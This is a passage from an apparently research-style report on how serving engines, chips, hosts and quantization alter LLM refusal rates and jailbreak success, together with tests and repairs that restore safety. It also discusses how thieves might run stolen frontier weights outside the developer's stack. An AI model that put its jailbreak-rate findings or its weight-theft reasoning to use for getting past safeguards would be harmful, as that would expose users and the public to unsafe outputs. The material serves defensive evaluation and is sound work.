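Σₜ TVₜ · Iₜ

Here TVₜ measures how far the relaxed rule shifts the token probabilities at position t, and Iₜ is the largest change in the expected score that the choice of token there can cause. The paper found that the shift is largest near the start of a reply, which is also where a single token can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

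Their repair applies the exact rule, or one close to it, to the early tokens and the relaxed rule to later ones. It cut attack success by up to 92.4% compared with the relaxed methods and kept 99.8% of their speedup. An operator can also do without a draft model, and the only drawback is slower generation.

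## Faults in serving software, on different chips and at different hosts

An operator can copy the developer's weights, chat template and sampling settings exactly and still get different replies. The code that does the model's arithmetic differs between kinds of chip, and each serving program organizes the work differently. Some of the differences in replies come from tiny rounding errors, and others from bugs or default settings that the operator never sees. Most studies of these problems measure maths, coding or tool use, and only a few count refusals, so there is much less evidence about safety than about capability.

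### Why identical weights give different outputs

Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, for example, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. A chip that rounds to BF16 after every addition gets

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first sum, 257 lies exactly between 256 and 258 and rounds down to 256. The same happens when the chip adds the other 1. Each output of a large matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and different chips and programs split these sums up differently.

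A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to batching (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes requests from many users together, and the batch size changes with demand. Most chip code adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one person's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many people assume the replies vary because a chip's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The article argues that this is not the main cause, because a typical pass through a language model rarely adds numbers in an order that depends on which core finishes first.

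Operators can prevent this by using code that performs calculations in the same order for every batch size. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) tested such code in vLLM with Gemma 4 31B. Seventy prompts, some about 130,000 tokens long, produced 700 outputs over two days, and every repeat was identical to the last byte. Commercial services in the same study were less consistent. Through both of Google's routes, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, but one or two labels changed between the two days, so testing on only one day would have missed the change.

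Other differences come from the code for a particular chip. A compiler, the program that translates the model's operations into a chip's instructions, may carry out some of them at higher precision because that runs faster. Many serving programs also use prefix caching, which saves the work done on the start of a prompt and reuses it when the same text appears again. The program then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of the sums. When two tokens have exactly the same score, the standard PyTorch library picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, but the program LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel search returns.

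Kaya's 8-bit builds showed that tiny errors can change much of a reply's wording without changing the overall rate of harmful answers. The best controlled study suggests that numerical differences between systems mostly have the same effect.

### Hidden defaults do more damage than arithmetic

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in six engines, the programs at the core of a serving stack. They used the same 16-bit precision and greedy decoding, processed one request at a time, and built the prompts themselves so that no engine would apply its own template. The largest gap appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on two types of Nvidia chip.

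| Engine | H100 chip | L40 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 61.7% |

Changing the chip moved each engine's score by less than one point, while changing the engine moved the score by up to 17 points. However, both chips come from Nvidia, so the result is little evidence of what would happen on another manufacturer's hardware.

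Two hidden defaults explain most of Ollama's shortfall. Even when the researchers configured it to leave their prompts unchanged, Ollama added a special token that marks the start of a text. Removing that token raised the model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. Maths solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap. LMDeploy added the same hidden token for this model, and removing it brought the score back to 78.2%.

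Numerical shortcuts had smaller and less consistent effects. Turning off prefix caching or changing how LMDeploy breaks ties moved scores on GPQA, a science test, by at most 3.5 points, and the direction depended on the model and the engine. GPQA has 198 questions, so 3.5 points is seven answers. Some of these changes altered which questions a model got right while leaving its accuracy exactly the same, so total scores can understate how much a model's answers change.

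Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, also found that differences in prompt handling can affect scores more than differences in arithmetic. LangChain, a popular toolkit, used the same loaded copy of Llama-3.2-1B as their baseline, yet it changed the model's scores by an average of 4.9 points under greedy decoding. vLLM, which does the arithmetic with its own code, barely changed that model's scores, but it changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's by an average of 2.5 points. The researchers attribute this change to the code vLLM runs on the chip. The differences were larger on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of social bias.

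Researchers often don't say which engine they used. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and examined 9,018 recent conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers published without code, only 36% named the engine. Unreported differences between engines could therefore explain some disagreements between studies of quantization.

### When a rounding error changes the experts

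Mixture-of-experts models have a step where a small error can have a large immediate effect. At each layer, a router scores the experts and keeps the k with the highest scores. The layer's output for an activation x is then

y = Σ gₑ·Eₑ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e and gₑ is its weight. GPT-OSS-20B uses the four top-ranked experts for each token, so a rounding error can swap the fourth and fifth if their scores are almost the same. Marbut and colleagues found that the top expert in this model had on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. A swap would therefore replace a little under a quarter of the combined weight at that layer. It would also send the token through different matrices, whereas an ordinary rounding error changes an activation only slightly.

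A swap would be especially worrying if a few "safety experts" controlled refusal. Some earlier research suggested that they do, because the router picks certain experts more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Marbut and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-OSS when they looked at individual experts, but it largely disappeared when they counted all four experts chosen for each token. When the prompt included safety instructions, more of the refusal behavior seemed to come from outside the expert layers.

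*RARE* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It ran each harmful request through a model twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant answer. The choice of experts differed much less between these two versions than between refusals of two different requests. In another test, translation and coding tasks reworded so that models would refuse them still used nearly the same experts as the originals. Routing seems to depend mainly on the subject of a request, so losing one expert is unlikely to switch off refusal by itself.

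Neither study introduced the kind of numerical error that a new chip would cause. Their results suggest that a large loss of safety through routing is less likely, but they don't show how many borderline refusals would change.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Claude intermittently gave worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and requires the same quality from all three. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's technical account, traces the problem to three faults that overlapped in time.

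| Fault | Models affected | Period in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, main fix September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong settings on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 12 | Not published |

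The routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. Few requests were misrouted until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change made the problem much worse. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had a far worse experience than the average user. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at only 0.18%. The postmortem does not explain why servers set up for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests.

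The wrong settings on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug took the longest to understand. Claude's software computed token probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handled them works in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have picked out the same most probable token then used slightly different numbers, and the software occasionally dropped that token. Anthropic had noticed the dropped token at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround.

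In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault. A large model's probabilities are spread over many chips, and sorting them all is slow, so the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to risk mistakes only among improbable tokens, but at certain batch sizes it could return completely wrong results, which the workaround had been hiding. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic replaced the approximation with an exact method, which was slightly slower.

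A sampler that drops the most probable token could weaken refusals more than ordinary rounding does. It can discard the usual opening of a refusal even when the model gives it a very high probability, though the model may still refuse in different words. Anthropic published no refusal rates for the affected servers, so no one outside the company knows whether refusals weakened.

Anthropic's routine checks included safety evaluations as well as benchmarks, but none detected the problems users were reporting. Refusals may have held up, the tests may have been too insensitive, or they may not have reached the affected servers. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, the company opened its investigation in early September, about a month after the first fault appeared. The postmortem gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated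 mistake, which kept its benchmark scores up. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody at first connected the surge of complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic has since started running quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who wondered whether the flexibility of using three chip platforms was worth the effect on customers. Anthropic had working versions on other chips to compare against, and Google's compiler team helped with the repair. A thief porting stolen weights to an unfamiliar chip would probably have neither. Anthropic traced its quality problems in April 2026 to changes in its products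 instead, and found that the software that runs the model was unaffected.

### The same open model at different hosts

Open-weight models provide a natural experiment in how models behave when someone other than the developer serves them. Dozens of companies run the same published weights on their own systems, and customers can compare the results.

In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared several hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. It ran the set 32 times per host with reasoning effort set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the median scores on August 15 and again five days later.

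| Host | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Azure fell short by four problems out of 30. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Customers who had asked for high effort got no error message. CompactifAI is a different case because it sells heavily compressed models, which it says keep their accuracy. OpenAI has since published a test that hosts can use to check details such as the format of tool calls.

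This comparison measured only maths. The tests on small Qwen3 models showed that reasoning effort can also affect refusals, but no one seems to have compared gpt-oss's refusals on Azure before and after the repair.

Moonshot found similar problems with Kimi K2 and built a tool to detect them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the first version, which compared hosts mainly on tool calls, where faults like the missing assistant header in vLLM do the most damage. When Moonshot investigated complaints about low benchmark scores for its reasoning model, it found that many came from wrong sampling settings, so it began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service. It also started checking that software sends the model's earlier thinking back to it on each turn.

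According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, one evaluation still showed a stark contrast between Moonshot's service and an outside host, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Moonshot released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that a host enforces the right sampling settings, then runs tests that each target a particular kind of failure. For example, competition maths problems with very long answers expose KV cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. Other tests cover text in images, visual questions, tool calls and coding. The full procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. It does not test refusals, so a host could pass every check and still serve a less safe model.

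Hosts also change over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly samples a service's outputs and raises an alert when their distribution changes. In November 2025, Moonshot's own Kimi K2 service triggered no alerts, while almost every sample from DeepInfra triggered one. A month later, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Batching alone can make a service look permanently unstable to this kind of monitor, so an alert does not mean that the model got worse.

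Outright substitution of a different model seems less common than these faults. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by testing what they do and don't know. It checked nine hosts of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, some of which used 8-bit or 4-bit formats, and flagged none of them as serving a different model. A finer comparison found one DeepSeek host whose answers differed from the reference more than its advertised 8-bit format would suggest. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found ordinary commercial differences between hosts, with speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varying more than price.

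### Where researchers measured safety

Pape and colleagues ran one safety test, giving two of their models jailbreak prompts from a collection called JailbreakBench. Llama-3.1-8B resisted almost all of them in every engine. Attacks on the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 51.8% of the time in vLLM, and this rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. This fits the idea that borderline decisions change first, since the model was already fulfilling about half the requests. The researchers traced the causes of engine differences only on maths and science questions, so the 8.9-point variation could come from a hidden default, numerical differences or both.

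Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), self-published by an independent research project, found a much larger gap. It compared three small models in Ollama at 4 and 8 bits, and in vLLM and a similar program called TGI at 16 bits. Each model received 468 safety prompts, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias and truthfulness. Llama-3.2-1B's overall safety score was 85.8% and 87.6% in the two Ollama builds but only 62.8% in vLLM and 62.5% in TGI. It refused over 92% of jailbreak prompts in Ollama and exactly half in vLLM and TGI. Its scores on general knowledge and science differed by at most 4 points, so a quality check would have missed most of the loss in safety. The safety gaps for the two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, were about 3 to 7 points.

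The less compressed builds were less safe, so rounding is an unlikely cause. Banterhearts suspects the chat template, because Ollama reads it from the model's GGUF file while vLLM and TGI build the prompt from separate tokenizer files. Replies from vLLM and TGI shared about 74% of their tokens, but those from Ollama shared only 20% to 28% with either, as if the model had received a different prompt. Sending identical token IDs to every program would have shown whether the template was the cause, but Banterhearts did not try this.

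The report's other weaknesses are that it ran each configuration once and counted refusals by searching for about 15 phrases. When a judge model relabelled the replies, its labels barely agreed with the phrase search, scoring 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but a drop of more than 40 points in jailbreak refusals is unlikely to be just noise. The report also casts more doubt on Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results, because it found that Llama-3.2-1B lost a large share of its refusals outside Ollama even without quantization.

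Differences between hosts can also mislead safety researchers. In a 2025 paper, Arun Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought, which would make the models harder to monitor. A later check found that legibility varied drastically between hosts of the same model, even among hosts that seemed to use the same number format. Jose accepted that poor serving had contaminated the results and that the evidence no longer supported some of the paper's conclusions.

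### One name, two refusal rates

In June 2026, one researcher sent the same 100 AdvBench requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a frontier model, through Google's own service and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to various hosts. Both routes used the same temperature and the same system prompt, which told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven judge models, each from a different company, all rated more of the OpenRouter responses as harmful compliance. The median rate across the judges was 57% for OpenRouter and 12% for Google.

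Random sampling can't account for a gap of that size. In a second run three days later, 36 of the 100 decisions on the OpenRouter route changed, but the number of requests fulfilled stayed at 57. Turning off Google's optional content filters made no difference. Nearly all of the gap came from the 85 less dangerous requests, on subjects such as fraud, hacking and piracy. By an automatic count that somewhat understates Google's figure, OpenRouter fulfilled 55 of these and Google five. Of the 14 most dangerous requests, such as those about explosives, OpenRouter fulfilled two and Google one.

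The researcher then used OpenRouter to choose between two Google services, Vertex and AI Studio. Vertex fulfilled about 27% of the requests and AI Studio only a few percent, although both reported the same dated version of the model. The cause is unknown. Some refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the prompt, so a hidden system prompt may explain part of the difference, but the model could also have invented the rule. The two services may also have been running different weights. Nothing in the experiment points to chips or rounding in particular.

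This evidence comes from one model, tested through one intermediary with an unusual system prompt, so it can't show how common such gaps are. Still, a model's name, even with its version number, may not be enough to identify which system was tested for safety. OpenRouter's rate for the same dated version also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, though the later figures each come from a single run.

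*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, examined the documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies to see whether users could connect published safety results to the systems they use. To pass, a provider had to identify the exact version it had tested, let users see which version was answering them, and say which changes would lead it to test again. None of the 13 met all three requirements. The paper also tested live services and found that behavior varied between hosts of DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single service, and over 30 days of repeated requests. The researchers could not determine what caused any of these differences because no provider tied its service to a particular tested version.

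*Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish safety measurements and six compare new versions with older ones, but they do not tie those results to the version that answers a given request. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that the rate at which some OpenAI models followed planted instructions changed by tens of percentage points while the service name stayed the same. Sometimes such changes are official policy. According to Google's documentation, the auto-updated name of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, so a safety result filed under that name can describe a model that Google no longer serves there.

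## Testing a changed deployment and restoring its safety

An operator can find most of these faults by comparing the changed system with one that works, but the comparison will miss any fault the two systems share. If a quantized copy and its 16-bit original both receive prompts without the assistant header, both may refuse less often, and the test will show no difference between them. It therefore makes sense to check the tokens first, then the chip code and the sampler, and to measure the effect of quantization last.

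| Possible fault | What to compare | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong template | Token IDs that reach the model, against a correct sequence | The developer |
| Faulty code for a new chip | Next-token probabilities, against a trusted system | The developer, or the weights plus an exact description of the architecture |
| Wrong sampling | Settings in force, against the recommended ones | The developer |
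| Quantized weights or cache | Replies to the same prompts, against the 16-bit version | The weights alone |

The template check doesn't require running the model. The operator formats a few conversations, prints the token IDs and checks that they exactly match the correct list. The conversations should include a system prompt, several turns and some tool calls, because one of Kimi K2's faults appeared only in conversations that already contained a tool call. The weights don't record the order in which the template uses its special tokens, so an operator who has only the weights has no correct list to compare against. That operator could try likely templates and keep the one that gives the best answers, but a model can answer ordinary questions well in a format that weakens its refusals.

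To check a new chip, the operator feeds identical token IDs to the new system and a trusted one, then compares the probabilities at every position. Small differences are normal. Running the trusted system at several batch sizes shows how large they usually are, and the new system's differences should be about the same size. Without a trusted system, a slow, simple program at 32-bit precision can provide the reference, but whoever writes it must know the exact architecture. The sampler needs its own test because errors can occur after the model computes the scores, as when Anthropic's compiler bug dropped the most probable token. At temperature 0, the sampler should return the token with the highest score at every batch size.

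Open models often come with a small file of recommended sampling settings, but the developer's own service may use different ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of hosted models, found that one developer's service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which works much like a repetition penalty.

Quantization is the only one of these faults that an operator can check for using the original weights alone as the reference. The operator has to run the original model only once, on a few hundred prompts, so the run can be slow. The original and quantized models should use the same software and scoring rule. In one test in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the rule for extracting answers raised a model's maths score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

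### How many prompts a test needs

The operator counts the refusals that quantization removes and the ones it adds. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if quantization were equally likely to remove or add a refusal.

Suppose an operator sends 250 harmful requests to both copies and the churn is 10%, so 25 requests change outcome. If 19 of these are lost refusals and 6 are new refusals, the refusal rate has fallen by 13/250, or 5.2 percentage points. If lost and new refusals were equally likely, 19 or more of the 25 changes would be lost refusals only 0.7% of the time, so the fall is probably real. If the churn is 20%, 50 requests change outcome, and a similar fall might consist of 31 lost refusals and 19 new ones. Chance alone would produce 31 or more lost refusals 6% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker.

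The number of prompts needed to detect a fall of size d when the churn is c is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · c / d²

The first constant limits false alarms to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a 5-point fall at 10% churn, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or 248 prompts.

| Churn | Detect a 5-point fall | Detect a 2-point fall | Show that any change is under 5 points |
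|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 | 343 |
| 20% | 495 | 3,092 | 686 |

These churn rates are realistic for 4-bit builds, since Kaya measured rates of 8% to 18.5%. Testing each copy on different prompts would usually require many more prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, asking both models the same questions cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

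The last column is for an operator who wants to show that a build is safe enough. Finding no significant fall doesn't show this. Kaya's hand labels showed no significant shift in the 4-bit Llama model with a forced start, but the 90% interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points, so a large change in either direction was still possible. To rule out a change of 5 points or more, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5. A test planned with the formula above has only a 60% chance of achieving this, even if quantization has no effect on the rate, because the interval has to stay within both limits. Singh uses that formula to plan such tests and describes the chance as 80%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula raises the chance to 80%, so the table uses 1.282.

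Published comparisons seldom meet this standard. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), Singh argues that tests of 4-bit models are routinely too small. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had set a limit in advance on acceptable change, and none had released the individual answers on the tasks in question. Larger tests can detect very small losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) used a version of McNemar's test to show that a 0.79% drop in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was almost certainly not due to chance.

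Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, covering models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The typical churn was about five times the typical net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Churn therefore occurs in larger models too, though these records measure accuracy rather than refusal.

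Another of Singh's experiments suggests that a test result applies only to the exact file tested. The experiment compared GPTQ and AWQ builds in eight combinations of model and task. In five of them, drawing a different sample of calibration text from the same source changed which method scored higher.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

A customer of a hosting company usually can't inspect token IDs or probabilities, but can compare the service's replies with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The customer sends the same prompts to both systems at the same temperature, several times each, and counts the positions at which pairs of replies have the same token or character. The test then calculates

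D = (average match between two trusted replies) + (average match between two replies from the service) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

If both systems produce the same distribution of replies, D is close to zero. If the three averages are 12, 14 and 10 positions, D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer repeats the calculation many times with both samples taken from the trusted copy and counts how often D reaches at least 6 by chance.

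With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, Gao and colleagues' test caught a typical case of quantization or watermarking about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It also had a better than even chance of detecting a model fine-tuned for only 42 steps. They then tested 31 services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama-3-8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

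A dishonest host could recognize unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using ordinary-looking queries. The test ranks the service's reply among many from a local copy of the genuine model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test was better than earlier ones at detecting a service that secretly used a 4-bit Gemma-2-9B for some replies.

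The other weakness is that honest hosts also differ in their settings, so a strict test can raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* addresses this by running the claimed model locally and measuring how surprising it finds each reply:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's probabilities for that position. The test uses the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

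With 200 requests, API-TAIL usually caught a host that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. Its detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged the 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The two earlier tests never detected this substitution when their thresholds allowed for the same range of honest settings. But API-TAIL failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an older version of the same model running on its developer's own platform.

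These identity tests are a poor guide to safety. API-TAIL treats 8-bit weights, a default system prompt and altered sampling as legitimate, and by design it removes changes that affect the whole batch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) ignores changes to temperature and reasoning effort because they don't earn the host extra profit. All of these changes can affect refusals, so a service could pass an identity test and still refuse less often than the system its developer evaluated.

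The choice of prompts matters too. Gao and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia, coding tasks and ordinary chat, which might not reveal a change that affects only harmful requests. Their test works with any prompts, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran it on AdvBench and JailbreakBench to check unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. That study warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts sampled. A failure shows only that the replies differ, so testers still have to count refusals to learn whether the service has become more or less safe.

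### Repairing a quantized model

If a test finds a faulty template, a chip bug or wrong settings, the remedy is to correct the fault. If rounding is the cause, the operator can try a different format or more bits, or apply one of several published repairs.

*Q-resafe* retrains part of the quantized model. It sends each training prompt to both the original and quantized models, and labels the original's reply as the better one. It then scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the model's prediction error and ignoring the sign. By default, it marks the 60% of weights with the highest scores as critical to safety. It then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies, changing only the marked weights and rounding the changes to the same low-bit format.

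In Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 0.3% at full precision. It rose to 42.3% after 4-bit quantization with QLoRA, which also fine-tunes the model, and Q-resafe reduced it to 1.8%. Rounding was probably not the main cause of the increase, because the rate was almost as high at 8 bits (41.7%). Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, even on harmless conversations like the ones used here. Updating only selected weights, as Q-resafe does, mainly saved time. In a separate test, Q-resafe and ordinary preference training of all the weights both reached 2.4%, but Q-resafe took 1.2 hours of GPU time and ordinary training took 3.8.

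A version of Q-resafe without retraining gives a better idea of how well the method repairs rounding damage. It keeps the marked weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest. An attack at temperature 0.95 succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B, 37.1% against the 4-bit AWQ build and 30.6% against the repaired one.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to prevent the damage during quantization. Their method multiplies each weight matrix by another matrix, T, and the activations by its inverse. This leaves the output unchanged before rounding but can make the numbers easier to round. Existing methods choose T to keep the output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also push the quantized model away from the base model, the version before safety training:

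loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − 0.75 · KL(base ‖ quantized)

KL measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The first term covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models disagree most.

With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best existing method and 62.6 at full precision. The gains were smaller for Llama-2-7B (48.9 to 49.7) and Qwen2-7B (66.5 to 66.8). The Llama-3.1 result may be inflated, because 0.75 was the best of five values tried on the same benchmark. The score was 58.1 with 0.5 and 59.0 with 1.0. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so these scores don't measure how often the model refuses. The researchers also report fewer successful attacks on Qwen2-7B using AdvBench.

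*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair earlier damage from fine-tuning. The method first trains a simple classifier at each layer of the original model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. It then quantizes the fine-tuned model, adjusting the scaling and the limits of the rounding range. The adjustment keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to their previous values and pushes those for harmful prompts to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

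The test models had been fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful. With weights and activations both at 8 bits, the repair cut the share of harmful replies from 44.2% to 8.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B. With both at 4 bits, Llama's rate fell to 2.9%, but its accuracy on general questions fell from about 48% to 28.4% and its replies became less coherent, so Tan and colleagues dismiss the apparent gain in safety. They did not measure over-refusal, which could rise if the method also pushes borderline harmless requests across the boundary.

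Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, leave the weights most important to safety and fairness unrounded. They score each weight by how sensitive the model's errors on harmful requests are to it, minus how sensitive the model's errors on ordinary text are to it. They compute a second score the same way for stereotypes and add the two. The 60% of weights with the highest totals stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4.

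| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Safe replies, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Safe replies, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

The Korean and Arabic results are too good to be explained by preserving the original model's safety alone. The protected model differs from the original only in the 40% of weights that were rounded, so either the rounding made it refuse far more or the measurement was wrong. None of the study's four safety tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, though it followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. The method also may not find weights specific to safety, since Li, Su and colleagues found that other methods pick different weights depending on the harmful requests used.

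Protecting so many weights gives up most of the memory savings from quantization. If 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest take 4.5 bits each, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 11.4 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model would then need about 100 gigabytes instead of 39. Protecting only 20% would reduce this to about 60 gigabytes. In Llama-3.1-8B, protecting 20% kept attack success on HEx-PHI at 6.7% but lowered accuracy on SafetyBench from 76.5% to 73.8%.

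| Repair | Data and models needed | Largest model tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Quantized model, its original or another safety-trained model, ordinary prompts | 7 billion | 1.2 hours of GPU time |
| Wee and colleagues | Chat and base models, 128 ordinary texts | 13 billion | Slightly worse text prediction |
| Tan and colleagues | Original and fine-tuned models, harmful and harmless prompts | 9 billion | 0.5 to 2.3 points of accuracy |
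| Al Hakim and colleagues | Full-precision model, harmful requests, stereotypes, ordinary text | 8 billion | Most of the memory saving |

All of these repairs except Q-resafe start from full-precision weights, so someone who has only a quantized file can't use them as published. Q-resafe retrains the quantized model, and *Q-resafe* suggests that another safety-trained model could supply the preferred replies if the original is unavailable. The operator must test the model again after any repair, because each one creates a new build with its own rounding errors. If the model has lost only a modest share of its refusals, switching to 8 bits may be simpler than any of these methods, provided the hardware has enough memory.

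## Running stolen frontier weights without the developer's serving stack

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has to run them without the developer's help. There are no public tests of a stolen frontier model, so any account of the risks has to draw on open models and on developers' own mistakes.

The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights. RAND argues that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, to use the model without restrictions. It estimates that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more employees need to know it. A thief may also be able to infer the architecture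 from the structure of the weights.

Running stolen weights without the developer's serving stack may be enough to get useful text out of a model, but it doesn't recreate the system the developer tested. How much the thief's version differs depends on what the thief took and which chips will run it.

### Three cases

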